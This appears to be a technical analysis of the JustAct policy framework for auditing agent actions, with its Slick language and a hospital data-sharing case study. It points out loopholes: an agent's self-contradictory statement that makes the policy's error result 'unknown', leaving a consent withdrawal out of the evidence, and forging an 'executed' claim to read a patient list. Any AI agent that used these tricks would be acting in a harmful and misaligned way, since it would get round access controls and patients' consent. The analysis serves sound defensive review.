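### Permitted now, or permitted when taken?

The abstract's claim that updated agreements can't refute a permission omits Theorem 3.20's condition about the basis. Whether the claim holds depends on the configuration in which the auditor applies the tests. An action is "permitted now" if it passes them in the current configuration, and it was "permitted when taken" if it passed them in the configuration at the time.

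The following timeline applies both readings to scout's action a. Agreement g2 is stricter than g1 and also requires company B to approve each reading.

| Step | Event | Current agreement | Is a permitted now? | Was a permitted when taken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The companies state g1 and agree on it | g1 | No: s1 and s2 are not yet statements | Scout has not taken it |
| 2 | The customer states s1, and scout states s2 and that it is the actor | g1 | Yes | Scout has not taken it |
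| 3 | Scout takes action a | g1 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Company B states "error if scout reads customer_123" | g1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | The companies state g2 and replace g1 with it | g2 | No: g1 is no longer an agreement | Yes |
| 6 | Scout takes a new action b, based on g1, to read the record of customer 456, who has consented | g2 | No | Yes |

Action b is prohibited under both readings. Its payload is valid and sourced, but g1 was no longer an agreement when scout took it.

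At step 2, before it reads anything, scout can calculate that a would be permitted. To behave well, agents need the "now" reading for such calculations.

Company B's hostile statement at step 4 has no effect. It would cause an error if it were in the payload, but scout has already fixed the payload without it. The result would have been the same if company B had made the statement before step 3, because nothing in g1 obliges scout to include it. Company B could make its opinion count by negotiating an agreement that requires its approval, as g2 does. Similarly, if the customer makes a statement withdrawing consent, s1 stays in the record, and under g1 scout could go on using it for new actions.

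At step 5, the abstract's claim is true if "permitted" means permitted when the action was taken. If it means permitted now, the claim is false, because the agents have refuted the earlier verdict by updating an agreement.

Esterhuyse and colleagues evidently intend the latter. They write that changing the agreements doesn't turn a well-behaved actor into a badly behaved one, because each action only has to be permitted "when it was enacted". In their case study, too, earlier actions are unaffected when the agents replace the initial agreement. But the formula permitted(c, a) doesn't refer to when the action happened, so an audit tool built directly from it and run on the current configuration will report a as prohibited from step 5 onwards.

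The same mistake can also wrongly clear an actor. Suppose scout acts on the basis of g2 a day before the companies adopt it. The action passes a check the following week because g2 is an agreement by then, even though the action was prohibited when scout took it.

Both readings were already present in the January 2025 version. It calls an agent "well-behaved" while all its actions are permitted, and an action is permitted only if its basis belongs to the current time. Esterhuyse and colleagues clearly didn't mean this condition to be reapplied to past actions when the time changes, because they also write that a move from time 1 to time 2 leaves actions permitted at time 1 unaffected. Reapplying it would make every agent that had acted under an earlier agreement an offender.

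### What an auditor has to find out

A verdict about the past is permanent in any system, simply because the past doesn't change. If company B had used an ordinary access-control program, it would still be true years later that the program had permitted the reading in March. The difficulty is in establishing what was true in March. An auditor of the ordinary program might need every rule and every fact that was in force at that moment. For a JustAct action, the auditor needs to know much less:

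- the payload, which shows whether the action was valid
- whether the authors had stated the messages in the payload by the time of the action
- whether the basis was an agreement at that time

The payload is part of the action, so the actor can be expected to have it. Esterhuyse and colleagues argue that actors should always be ready to prove that their actions were justified, and should not be able to hide them.

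Statements never disappear, so if a message in the payload is not a statement today, it wasn't one in March either, and the actor misbehaved. But a message that is a statement today may have become one only in April. For example, the customer might have agreed to consent after the fact because company A asked for a favour. Esterhuyse and colleagues say that a lenient auditor can presume that the statements were made before the action.

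The prototype removes the need for this presumption. An agent can take an action only if it already holds every message in the payload, and it can't hold a message that nobody has stated. The paper also includes a theorem that every action taken is sourced, but this follows directly from a definition that counts any message in the payload of a taken action as stated. The protection comes from the rule about what an agent must hold before it acts, because a system without that rule could satisfy the definition and still let actors collect their evidence after acting.

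The agreements are harder, because the configuration doesn't contain their history. When the agents adopt a new list, it overwrites the old one, and neither actions nor statements have dates. Consider two versions of events:

1. The companies agree on g1, scout takes action a, and the companies then replace g1 with g2.
2. The companies agree on g1, replace it with g2, and scout then takes action a.

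If the statements are the same, both versions end in the same configuration, in which scout has taken action a and g2 is the current agreement. But action a was permitted when taken in version 1 and prohibited when taken in version 2. An auditor therefore cannot work out which verdict is right from the final configuration alone, and also has to know when scout acted and which agreements applied at that time.

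The prototype does keep this information, but in a separate log of all events. Esterhuyse and colleagues provide an inspection tool that displays the log and breaks down the permission decision for each action. The guarantee about the past thus relies on this log, which is not part of a configuration as defined.

Repeated actions make the log even more important. An action consists only of an actor, a basis and some messages, with no date or serial number. If scout takes an action after step 5 with the same parts as action a, the configuration doesn't change, because a is already among the actions taken. An action permitted in March and an identical one prohibited in June would therefore appear as a single entry among the actions taken.

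The prototype checks only that the agent has taken an action with the right effect, so the definitions don't prevent scout from citing a in June to read the record again. The companies might assume that replacing g1 ends such access. To make sure it does, they would need another rule, for example that each action allows only one reading or that the data store checks the current agreements.

### Two ways to keep the dates

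The January 2025 version stored the history of agreements. Each agreement paired a message with the time it applied to, and new agreements did not overwrite old ones. To be permitted, an action also had to pass a fourth test, that the time of its basis was current. When Amy and Bob moved from time 1 to time 2, the rule that Amy must confirm remained on record as the agreement for time 1. Esterhuyse and colleagues noted that only the fourth test's result could change from pass to fail.

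An auditor could then look up whether g1 had been an agreement at time 1. But that version defined an action as taken at the time of its basis. If scout acted during time 2 and cited the agreement for time 1, the action would fail the test at time 2. An auditor at time 3 who had only the action would see a basis from time 1 and could not tell that scout had acted late. The auditor therefore needs independent evidence of when the actor acted, as well as a dated list of agreements.

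In a footnote to the current version, Esterhuyse and colleagues outline an arrangement that needs less synchronisation. Everyone accepts one fixed authority, and every message it states counts as an agreement. To decide whether a sourced action is also based, an auditor only has to check that the authority wrote its basis. Statements never disappear, so agreements don't either, and an action that has once been permitted always meets the condition in Theorem 3.20. The abstract's claim therefore holds even for "permitted now", but nobody can ever remove an agreement.

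The footnote also suggests a way to limit that drawback. Each action would have a timestamp and contain proof that the authority had approved the basis for that time. Approvals would be irrevocable, but each could cover a short period, and the authority could decline to issue the next one. Agents would then need to synchronise only their clocks, perhaps through GPS. If the authority approved g1 for March only, scout's action in March would remain permitted, but an action dated April would not be permitted. The auditor would still have to trust the timestamp.

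### Why auditors reach the same verdict

Suppose an auditor from company A and another from company B examine action a in the same configuration. They evaluate the same payload with the same functions, and they have the same list of agreements because JustAct requires the agents to share it. Neither needs to search for statements outside the payload, because such statements can't affect the result. The auditors' employers, locations and other knowledge therefore make no difference, but both must see the entire payload, including any confidential messages in it.

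This works only if the policy language makes the truth of a fact depend on the policy alone, and not on the date or on who asks. Esterhuyse and colleagues give Prolog, a logic programming language, as an example that would need changes. Some Prolog queries run forever, and no general method can identify them all in advance, so an auditor might never get an answer.

The evaluator in the JustAct case study avoids endless runs by limiting reasoning to 30,000 steps. If a policy exceeds the limit, the evaluator returns "error" and the policy is invalid. The limit has to be part of the fixed rules. If company B's auditor used a limit of 10,000, a complicated payload could pass at company A and fail at company B, even though both had the same documents.

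Esterhuyse and colleagues wrote the definitions and theorems in Rocq, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from the rules of Rocq's logic. Rocq has checked the results about growing configurations and the claim that the prototype's changes always make a configuration grow. It has also checked that there is a procedure to decide whether an action that an agent has taken is permitted. The procedure returns a proof that the action is permitted or a proof that it is not. It takes an action and a configuration as inputs, so an auditor who wants the verdict for March must supply the configuration from March.

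Rocq has not checked the evaluator, which works out the facts that a policy makes true. The formal version leaves it as a parameter, which can be any function that takes a policy and returns a finite list of facts. The theorems hold for any such function that always finishes and gives the same answer for the same policy, so they can't show that its answers are correct. If a fault prevented the evaluator from ever returning "error", every payload would be valid, and an agent could read records without consent as long as its action was sourced and based. Theorem 3.20 would still hold, and all auditors with the same faulty evaluator would keep reaching the same wrong verdict.

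The case study ran on a separate program written in Rust. Esterhuyse and colleagues wrote the Rocq definitions to mirror this program, but no proof connects the two. The Rocq definitions don't cover the program's evaluator or its parser, which turns the text of a policy into rules. Esterhuyse and colleagues hope to combine everything in one verified program. Until then, an auditor who relies on the Rust program has to trust that it reads and evaluates policies as the definitions require.

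## How can policies with exceptions give lasting verdicts?

Slick, JustAct's policy language, allows rules with "not", such as the rule in g1 that reading a record is an error if the customer has *not* consented. But while g1 is in force, no new statement can change the verdict on scout's action.

This works because Slick's evaluator reads only the payload, which scout fixed when it acted. So "not consent" means that consent doesn't follow from the messages in the payload, whatever other messages may exist. The 2024 conference paper by Esterhuyse and colleagues already relied on this, but instead of Slick it used a version of Datalog that allows "not".

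Changing the payload can change the verdict, however. Suppose that four messages are on record: g1, the customer's consent s1, scout's statement s2, and an objection t1 in which company B states "error if scout reads customer_123". Scout could combine them in several ways:

| Payload | Does "error" follow? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| g1, s2 | Yes, because the customer's consent is missing | Prohibited |
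| g1, s1, s2 | No | Permitted |
| g1, s1, s2, t1 | Yes, because of company B's objection | Prohibited |

Adding s1 creates the permission, and adding t1 removes it. But each payload belongs to a different action, so once scout has acted on g1, s1 and s2, nobody can add t1.

### Rules, errors and authors

In Slick, facts are phrases such as "scout reads customer_123", and the keywords "same" and "diff" test whether terms are identical or different. A Slick variable can stand for a whole phrase, rather than only a single name as in Datalog, so the pattern "Sayer says Fact" matches anything that anyone says.

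Every variable in a rule's conclusion must also appear in a condition of that rule that has no "not". Suppose Pam, a hospital patient, wants to let everyone read her scan. She can't write "Agent may read", because nothing limits what "Agent" stands for, but "Agent may read if actor Agent" works because JustAct adds the actor's name to every payload.

In a simple Datalog program, a reviewer can read the proof tree for a permission. In Slick, the proof tree is for "error" instead, and a payload is valid if no such tree exists. A reviewer can therefore see why an invalid payload failed. The agreement in the hospital case study includes the rule "error if error Reason", which lets other rules attach an explanation to the error.

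Valid payloads are harder to explain. Esterhuyse's doctoral thesis, *Specification-Centric Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which includes an earlier version of JustAct, points out that a fact is false only because no rule could derive it. To explain why it is false, one would have to exclude every rule. The thesis offers no solution, and in practice auditors have to rerun the evaluator on the whole payload.

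JustAct marks the authors of rules with conditions as well as those of plain facts, and puts the name in front of the conclusion. Suppose Pam lets iris, an AI agent at a research institute, read her scan if the hospital approves. Her message contains one rule, from which JustAct produces two:

```
iris may read if hospital approves.
pam says (iris may read) if hospital approves.
```

JustAct doesn't add a name to the condition, so iris could satisfy it by stating "hospital approves" itself. To prevent this, Pam should write "if hospital says approved", which only a message from the hospital can properly satisfy.

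### When rules contradict each other

A payload combines rules by authors who may know little about each other's work, so contradictions are likely. Esterhuyse and colleagues give an example in which Amy, Bob and Dan contribute one rule each:

```
amy leads if bob leads.
bob leads if not amy leads.
dan leads.
```

The two rules give no consistent answer to whether Amy leads. If she doesn't, Bob's rule makes him a leader, and then Amy's rule makes her one too. If she does, her rule requires that Bob lead as well, but his rule makes him a leader only if she isn't one.

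Under the popular "stable model" approach, a model must make every fact true or false in a way that fits all the rules. This program has no such model, so the approach can't usefully answer even whether Dan leads. Other programs have more than one. Baumgartner's *The Well-Founded Model* uses a game in which a position wins if a player can move from it to a position that doesn't win. If the only moves from positions a and b are to each other, one stable model makes a the winning position and another makes it b, so two auditors could pick different models and disagree.

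Slick instead uses the well-founded semantics, which Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf set out in *The well-founded semantics for general logic programs*. It gives every program a single result by adding a third value, "unknown". The method alternates between two lists:

- **Certain facts:** apply the rules, accepting "not X" only if X is already impossible.
- **Possible facts:** apply the rules, accepting "not X" unless X is certain.

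Any fact missing from the list of possible facts is impossible. The evaluator repeats both steps until the lists stop changing. For the three leaders, this happens quickly:

| Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Certain facts, round 1 | Dan leads | Nothing is impossible yet, so Bob's rule doesn't apply |
| Possible facts, round 1 | Dan, Bob and Amy lead | It isn't certain that Amy leads, so Bob's rule applies, and then Amy's does |
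| Certain facts, round 2 | Dan leads | It is possible that Amy leads, so Bob's rule still doesn't apply |

Dan therefore leads, and it is unknown whether Amy or Bob does. The contradiction between Amy and Bob doesn't affect the answer about Dan. In the simpler program "sun if not clouds", no rule can produce "clouds", so "clouds" is impossible and "sun" becomes certain in round 2. Slick therefore treats a missing fact as false, not unknown.

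Czenko, Tran and colleagues also chose this semantics in *Nonmonotonic Trust Management for P2P Applications*, which adds a restricted form of "not" to an existing family of policy languages. They wanted to express online communities' access decisions, which can be non-monotonic.

When JustAct checks a payload, it treats "unknown" like "false", because neither is true. This creates a loophole. Suppose the customer has not consented, and scout makes this statement:

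```
s3, by scout:
    customer_123 says consent if not customer_123 says consent.
```

Scout then acts on the payload g1, s2, s3. The customer's consent follows only if it doesn't follow, so it is unknown. The rule in g1 about missing consent therefore makes "error" unknown too. The rule in g1 against forged statements doesn't make "error" true either, because the marked copy of s3 depends on the same contradiction. "Error" is not true, so the payload is valid by the published definitions. Scout has stated s2 and s3, and g1 is an agreement, so every auditor would conclude that the action was permitted.

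One way to close this loophole is to change the definition of validity so that "error" has to be false. Adding a rule that tests for the customer's consent wouldn't work, because the rule's result would be unknown too. Contradictions that don't affect "error", such as the one between Amy and Bob, would remain harmless. Slick's interpreter already lists unknown facts separately, so it has the information this change needs. The evaluator in the Rocq version returns only the true facts, so it would have to return the unknown ones too.

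### Why auditors need the same limit and the same software

Because variables can stand for whole phrases, even a very short policy can run forever. Esterhuyse's thesis gives this example:

```
it is raining.
Fact is true if Fact.
```

The evaluator derives "(it is raining) is true" from "it is raining", then "((it is raining) is true) is true", and so on. Esterhuyse describes the trouble this could cause in an audit. Amy checks a policy successfully and acts on it, but three hours later the auditor's evaluation of it times out. The auditor can't tell whether the policy was invalid or Amy had designed it to time out.

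A time limit wouldn't solve this, because the same calculation can take longer on one computer than on another. Slick instead limits the number of steps to 30,000. It treats any policy that exceeds the limit as an error, which also prevents a form of cheating. If the evaluator ignored everything past the limit, actors could try to design payloads in which the error came too late to count. In Slick, an oversized payload only invalidates the actor's own action.

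Auditors need the same software as well as the same limit. Two evaluators might apply rules in a different order or count steps differently, so one might finish a payload on which the other reaches the limit of 30,000 steps. Versions of JustAct also differ, because the one in the thesis limited how deeply phrases could be nested, for example to ten levels, instead of counting steps. It would reject a small payload that produces a phrase twelve levels deep, which the current version could accept. It could also accept a payload that needs 40,000 steps but produces only shallow phrases, which the current version would reject.

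The way authors are marked has also changed. The current version adds "customer_123 says consent", whereas the older thesis version would add something like "consent within (customer_123 1)", where 1 is the message number. If an auditor used the older software, g1 would never match the customer's consent, and scout's permitted action would appear prohibited.

The companies should therefore agree on an exact version, for example by including a hash of the program in their agreement, and keep a copy that still runs. Esterhuyse and colleagues published the interpreter's source code with their January 2025 paper, including a file listing the exact versions of the libraries it uses.

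### How an actor can leave out a withdrawal

The actor chooses the payload, and may leave out a message that would have changed the verdict. Suppose that the hospital and iris's institute want patients to be able to withdraw their consent, and agree on h1:

```
h1, by a consortium of the hospital and the institute:
    error if Agent reads (scan of Patient)
        and not Patient says (Agent may read).
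    error if Agent reads (scan of Patient)
        and Patient says (Agent must stop).
    error if Sayer says (Other says Fact).
```

p1, by pam, in March:
    iris may read.

p2, by pam, in May:
    iris must stop.

r1, by iris, in June:
    iris reads (scan of pam).
```

If iris acts on the payload h1, p1, p2, r1, the withdrawal rule produces "error" and the action is prohibited. But iris can leave out p2. The payload h1, p1, r1 contains Pam's consent and produces no error. Its messages are all on record and h1 is an agreement, so the action is permitted.

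The verdict stays the same even if the auditor has a copy of p2, signed by Pam a month before iris read the scan, and whatever the law says about withdrawn consent. The verdict also doesn't show whether iris was dishonest, because Pam may have sent p2 only to the hospital, in which case iris never knew about it.

Because Blaze and colleagues left "not" out of PolicyMaker, a missing document could never cause a wrongful grant. Esterhuyse and colleagues have given up this protection. Under h1, a missing withdrawal can cause a wrongful grant, and the agent that benefits decides whether to include the withdrawal.

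In h1, the rule about consent produces an error if Pam's message is missing, so iris has to include it. The weakness is in the rule about withdrawals, which produces an error if Pam's message is present, so iris does better to leave it out. Anyone reviewing an agreement should look for errors that depend on somebody having said something, and ask whether the actor could leave that message out.

Authors can make an inconvenient rule harder to leave out by putting it in the same message as something the actor needs, because actors can't include only part of a message. In the case study, a hospital claims control of its patient data in the same message that defines the task producing the data. Anyone who wants to process the data needs this message, so they also need the hospital's authorisation. A user called Dan claims control of the same data in a separate message, which everyone leaves out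 because nobody needs it.

Leaving out messages is sometimes desirable. If actors had to include every statement on record, Dan could block the hospital's work by making unfounded claims.

Combining rules also has limits. The same hospital puts its list of patients in the same message as the rule that checks their consent, so that actors can't use the rule while leaving a patient off the list. But if the hospital later publishes a longer list, actors can still use the old message, which stays on record. Similarly, Pam can't add a condition to the consent she gave in March.

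### Turning absence into evidence

To make withdrawals count, the agreement can require a signed and dated statement that no withdrawal exists. Suppose the hospital sets up a registry to which patients send their withdrawals. In the agreement for 10 June, the consortium replaces the rule about withdrawals with this one:

```
error if Agent reads (scan of Patient)
    and not registry says (no withdrawal by Patient before june_10).
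```

If a patient has not withdrawn consent, the registry signs a statement saying so, and iris includes it in the payload. For Pam, the registry refuses. Without the registry's statement, the payload produces "error", so leaving it out no longer helps iris. If iris tried to write the statement itself, the rule against forged statements would produce an error instead. (This assumes that JustAct rejects payloads in which "error" is unknown, since iris could otherwise use a contradiction to imitate the registry.)

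Slick can't look up today's date, because the same policy must always give the same result. In this example, the date comes from the agreement, which the consortium replaces every day. If iris acts on 11 June using the agreement for 10 June, the action is prohibited because that agreement is no longer in force. These daily replacements require a lot of synchronisation. The dated approvals that Esterhuyse and colleagues suggest in a footnote would reduce the need for it.

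This idea resembles the revocation service that Blaze and colleagues described in 1996, which regularly confirms that keys are still valid. The idea has three main drawbacks.

The verdict now depends on the registry's honesty and accuracy. If the registry overlooks p2 and states that Pam hasn't withdrawn, iris's action is permitted, and it stays permitted even if the registry later corrects itself. To show with p2 that the registry was at fault, Pam would have to prove that the registry had received it in time. The registry should therefore sign a receipt for every withdrawal. It also has to learn of every withdrawal, including one that a patient gives to a doctor on paper.

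A statement about withdrawals before 10 June doesn't cover one that Pam makes that morning, so iris could still read her scan at noon. Daily statements for 10,000 patients already require 10,000 signatures a day, and hourly statements would shorten the gap but require 24 times as many. The registry could sign a single list instead, but every agent that used it would learn the names of all the patients on it.

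If the registry is offline, iris can't get permission to read any scans, even those of patients who still consent. Wrongly refusing access is usually safer than wrongly granting it, and somebody will notice and complain. But in a hospital a delay can harm patients, so the agreement may need an exception for emergencies. That exception should require positive evidence, such as a doctor's signed statement. Otherwise, actors could use it to get around any refusal.

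### What a missing fact means

Under a *closed-world* reading, anything that doesn't follow from the available information is false. Under an *open-world* reading, it may be true or false. JustAct uses a closed-world reading, but applies it only to the payload. For Pam's withdrawal, the possibilities are:

| Reading | What it means if there is no withdrawal | What happens if p2 turns up later |
|---|---|---|
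| Closed world, applied to the whole record | Pam has not withdrawn | The verdict may change |
| Open world | Pam may or may not have withdrawn | It settles a question that was still open |
| Closed world, applied to the payload | The payload contains no withdrawal | The verdict stays the same |

The language described in *SecPal Reference* (Becker, Fournet and Gordon, 2006) checks a request's conditions, including any that contain "not", against the current database of policies and credentials. A request that succeeds one day can therefore fail the next if somebody adds a withdrawal to the database. To reproduce the original decision, an auditor needs the database as it was at the time. For a JustAct action, the payload takes the place of that database.

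Policy authors can also check in advance how their rules handle missing information. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016) presents tools that automatically verify properties of a policy and account for missing attributes. A similar check on h1 could have shown the consortium that iris can gain a permission by leaving out p2.

An auditor who reports only that iris's action was "permitted" under h1 may lead readers to think that Pam had not withdrawn her consent. It would be more accurate to report that the payload contained her consent and no withdrawal. To find out whether she had withdrawn it, the auditor would have to ask Pam and the hospital.

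## How does this work when hospitals share patient data?

Medical data that could improve treatment is often spread across several organisations, and rules limit who may process it. Müller, van der Nat and colleagues, some of whom work at the St. Antonius hospital in the Netherlands, say this is why clinical pathways (planned courses of care) are hard to improve. The hospital also took part in Enabling Personalised Interventions (EPI), a Dutch project to build "digital twins", computer models that help predict how a patient will respond to treatment.

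Brane, part of EPI's software, runs calculations on data that different institutions control. *Exploring the Enforcement of Private, Dynamic Policies on Medical Workflow Execution* (2022) describes adapting it to medical data so that each institution can decide how far to cooperate. Esterhuyse and colleagues rebuilt Brane's main functions in JustAct as their case study. The hospital and SURF, a Dutch research institute, are real participants in EPI, but their behaviour in the study is fictitious, as are the users Amy, Bob and Dan.

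### Roles and rules

Brane has four kinds of service:

- A **driver** defines a workflow, which is a set of tasks that may use each other's results, and reads the final result.
- A **planner** assigns the tasks to workers.
- A **checker** authorises a plan if it follows the policies of the checker's own institution.
- A **worker** runs tasks.

In the JustAct version, each institution or user is a single agent that can take several of these roles. The agents decide among themselves who runs each task, and the scenarios have no central planner.

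All five scenarios start with one agreement, consortium 1. Under its rules, a task's name includes its driver, as in (amy count-patients), and only that driver may define the task's inputs and outputs. A task can run only after the tasks that produce its inputs have run. By running a task, an agent reads all its inputs and writes all its outputs.

The remaining rules protect the owners of data. Here are two of them, with simpler variable names:

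```
Data involves Agent if Agent controls Data.
(Task Output) involves Agent if Task has input Data
    and Task has output Output and Data involves Agent.
```

If the hospital controls a list of patients, the list "involves" the hospital, and so does anything that tasks compute from the list, directly or through earlier results. Before reading data, a worker needs an authorisation from every agent that the data involves. The idea comes from the original Brane, which Alsayed Kassem, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe in *The EPI framework*.

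### Amy's patient count

Amy is a data scientist who wants to know how many patients St. Antonius has. The agents make seven statements:

| Statement | Content |
|---|---|
| surf 1 | SURF supplies a program that counts entries |
| amy 1 | The task count-patients takes SURF's program and the hospital's patient list, and outputs num-patients |
| st-antonius 1 | The hospital supplies the list and controls it |
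| dan 1 | Dan controls the list |
| st-antonius 2 | The hospital may read the list for Amy's task, and the task is "executed" |
| amy 2 | The task end takes num-patients, and this task is "executed" |
| st-antonius 3 | Amy may read num-patients for the task end |

"Executed" is misleading here, because the task runs only after an agent takes an action with the statement in its payload.

The hospital decides to run count-patients itself, since the work is small and the list is very sensitive. Once it has made its second statement, it takes this action:

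**(st-antonius, consortium 1, [surf 1, amy 1, st-antonius 1, st-antonius 2])**

The action passes all three tests. It is valid because the payload contains the hospital's authorisation and no rule produces "error". It is sourced because each message's author has stated it, and it is based because consortium 1 is an agreement. The hospital may therefore read the program and the list and write the count. It then does so in the shared data store.

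The hospital leaves out dan 1. If it included Dan's claim, the list would also involve Dan, and without his authorisation the payload would produce an error.

Amy still can't read the result. The task computed num-patients from the list, so the number involves the hospital too. Amy states amy 2, which defines a task just for reading the number, but a payload without the hospital's authorisation produces an error. She can't write the authorisation herself, because the rule accepts only one that the hospital has stated, so she has to wait for the hospital to state it if she is to stay within the rules.

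The hospital reasons that a total alone reveals nothing sensitive, and issues st-antonius 3. Amy then acts on a payload containing every statement except Dan's. JustAct could not have forced the hospital to answer, because it can't oblige an agent to do something by a deadline. If the hospital had stayed silent, Amy could not have told whether it was refusing or its system was down.

### A gap in the published rules

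In the next scenario, Bob wants to use a four-step workflow to count the patients who have consented to the use of their data. The hospital won't run Bob's filtering program on its own computers, but it trusts SURF with the patient list, so SURF agrees to run step 2 and the hospital runs step 3. Esterhuyse and colleagues point out that the hospital could take its action for step 3 before SURF has taken its action for step 2. SURF's statement that step 2 is "executed" satisfies the policy, so only the missing data would delay the hospital.

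This has a more serious consequence, which they don't discuss. They argue that Amy has to include the hospital's statements to show that the earlier tasks have run. But nothing in the published text of consortium 1 limits who may say that a task is "executed". Amy could make this statement instead:

```
amy 3, by amy:
    (amy peek) has input ((st-antonius patients-2024) patients).
    (amy peek) executed.
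    (st-antonius patients-2024) executed.
```

The last line refers to the hospital's task that produces the patient list. Suppose Amy acts on a payload containing only consortium 1 and amy 3. The payload shows that the earlier task has run but doesn't contain the hospital's claim of control, so Amy needs no authorisation and no rule produces "error". The action lets her read the patient list itself, and every auditor would conclude that the action was permitted.

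The January 2025 rules by Esterhuyse and colleagues would have prevented this. They also required a task to be "ready", which only its driver could declare, and the hospital declared it in the same message in which it claimed control. But those rules wouldn't have protected the count. Amy is the driver of count-patients, so she could have declared it ready in a new message that didn't mention the patient list.

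One solution would be for the data store to keep the statements behind each piece of data, and for auditors to require anyone who reads the data to include those statements in their payload. The hospital's claim of control would then accompany both the list and the count.

### Delegation, a list of names and an emergency

The third scenario shows that unrelated workflows don't delay each other. If Amy's system crashes at the start, Bob can still finish his count.

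In the fourth, the hospital no longer wants to approve every task individually, so it states a rule authorising any task run by an agent it trusts. In the January 2025 version, the hospital calls itself and SURF "highly trusted", and it trusts any agent that either of them describes in the same way. SURF can then read the patient list without asking, even while the hospital's system is down. SURF can also vouch for another institution, but that institution can't vouch for anyone else.

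The hospital then makes a statement naming Billy, Wally and Berty as patients. The statement includes a rule meant to authorise a task if trusted agents report that the patients consent. As published, the rule can't detect missing consent, because its test depends on a fact that no published rule produces. Under the January 2025 agreement, a claim that one patient consents would be enough to authorise the task, and SURF could make that claim itself. Under the current agreement, the rule has no effect because the format for authorisations has changed.

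The last scenario has a similar mistake. SURF regrets supplying its counting program without conditions, and the hospital wants to keep control of the list without approving every use of the count. The agents therefore replace consortium 1 with consortium 2. The hospital can now declare the count "insensitive", so that nobody needs the hospital's approval to read it. But the new rule for SURF establishes that SURF's task involves SURF, whereas the current rules depend on whether the *data* involves SURF. As published, the new rule gives SURF no control over the program. The software may contain corrected rules, so an auditor should always examine the version that the agents used.

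Later, an administrator suspects that sensitive data has leaked to Dan through a flaw in the data store, and empties the list of agreements to stop all activity. This prohibits any new action, because no agreement is left to serve as its basis. When the administrator finds that it was a false alarm and restores consortium 2, work resumes.

This emergency stop works only on agents that follow the rules. Because the data store doesn't check the current agreements, an agent could still cite an earlier action to read the same data again. If Dan really had found a flaw in the store, he wouldn't have needed an action. In a real leak, the administrator would also have to shut down the store.

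### What the auditor sees

One window of the prototype's log inspector lists every event, including statements, actions, and data reads and writes. When the auditor selects an action, another window shows the actor, the payload, the result of each part of the permission decision, and the effects.

A published screenshot shows the hospital's action that created the patient list. The inspector marks the permission "OK" and gives the effect, which is that St. Antonius writes the list. Below this are the facts that follow from the payload, such as the hospital's control of the list. (These facts are in the notation of the January 2025 version.)

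To investigate Amy, an auditor could start with the event in which she read num-patients, find the action she cited for it, and open the payload. It would contain the hospital's authorisation but not the reasons for it. The hospital may have thought carefully about whether a total could identify anyone, or it may have approved the request automatically.

The log of actions doesn't show what the data contained either. Policies in the case study refer to data by name, so they can't distinguish between different contents. If count-patients had written the patients' names into num-patients by mistake, the payload and the verdict would have been the same. To rule this out, the auditor would need to examine the data or the program that produced it.

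### How strong is the evidence?

The case study shows that JustAct's rules can express a realistic division of work between institutions. It gives little evidence of how well agents would cope with these rules in practice, because each agent follows a short script. Amy's script waits until SURF's program is available and then issues amy 1. It also lists the exact facts that must be true before she acts, so she never has to work out what evidence she needs.

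Finding that evidence could be the hardest part. With *n* statements on record, an actor has up to 2ⁿ selections to consider. Amy's scenario has seven statements and therefore 128 selections, but 40 statements would give more than a trillion. A sensible actor would ignore most of them, and Esterhuyse and colleagues suggest designing agreements that narrow the search, or using existing logic solvers. But they don't measure how much computation the search takes, even for their own scenarios. An actor may also need a statement that doesn't exist yet, and then have to work out whom to ask for it.

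The January 2025 version reports average running times of between 0.8 and 2.0 milliseconds per scenario over ten runs. These times cover the scripted agents' work and the evaluation of their policies. They exclude network delays because all agents shared the memory of one computer. The current version omits the figures but still calls the performance acceptable.

The agents also did not try hard to cheat. The files that Esterhuyse and colleagues published in January 2025 include scripts for the scenarios and an example of an invalid action, but Dan's only attempt to cheat in the case study is a claim that everyone can ignore. An agent looking for the easiest valid payload might have found the gap that lets Amy read the patient list.

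None of the agents uses a language model, so the study provides no evidence on whether a language-model agent could find a valid payload or would wait for an authorisation as Amy does. Esterhuyse and colleagues have not yet connected their system to the real Brane or run its agents on separate machines.

### Keeping the patient list private

When the hospital gives SURF the statement about Billy, Wally and Berty, SURF learns who the hospital's patients are. This is hard to avoid in JustAct because a careful actor has to check its payload before acting, and so must read every message in the payload, just as an auditor does. The hospital and SURF could at least choose an auditor they both trust.

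SURF could also forward the statement to Dan without breaking any rule, because JustAct's policies govern actions, and sending a message doesn't count as one. The hospital can choose whom it sends the statement to, but nothing it writes in the statement can limit what SURF does with it. Esterhuyse and colleagues would like to add permissions for communication but don't yet know how to do so without giving agents too much extra work.

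The simplest suggestion for hiding the names is to leave them out of the policy. The hospital could check each patient's consent privately and state only that there is "sufficient consent". SURF would learn no names, but the auditor would no longer see the evidence of consent and would have to rely on the hospital's statement.

A trusted third party could instead examine the complete payload. This could be a program on secure hardware that receives the action and reveals only whether it is permitted. SURF would have to trust the answer, and an auditor who wanted to check it independently would still need the names.

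Esterhuyse and colleagues also discuss three cryptographic methods:

- **Homomorphic encryption** makes it possible to calculate with encrypted data. An auditor could evaluate the policy without seeing the patient list.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs** let someone prove a claim without revealing the evidence for it. SURF could receive a proof that the action was permitted, but not the list behind it.
- **Multi-party computation** lets several parties calculate a result together while keeping their own data secret from each other.

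These methods would also limit forwarding, since SURF can't pass on names it has never seen. Researchers have already applied all three to logic languages similar to Slick. Curie, a system for sharing medical data, uses homomorphic encryption to make decisions that depend on sensitive data, but its policies are less flexible than JustAct's. Esterhuyse and colleagues haven't built any of these methods into JustAct. Adding them would require translating the policies into a suitable cryptographic form and would slow audits.

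Hiding a policy also makes its mistakes harder to find. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the hospital's rule permits an action, but not that the rule does what the hospital intended. With the faulty consent rule and the January 2025 agreement, such a proof could be valid even if no patient had consented, and an auditor who couldn't read the rule would be unlikely to notice.

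## Which policy changes can overturn a past permission?

JustAct keeps every statement on record, so only a change to the agreements can later alter a verdict. Most organisations rely on less durable documents. Certificates expire, managers take back authority, clerks correct records, and courts strike down rules. Some of these changes affect only what an agent may do next, while others also affect how people judge its past actions.

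### What a certificate asserts

Suppose company A signs a certificate that ties a cryptographic key to its agent scout from 1 March to 30 June. The company can revoke the certificate early, for example if somebody steals the key. Issuers usually announce this in a revocation list, which they sign, date and regularly replace.

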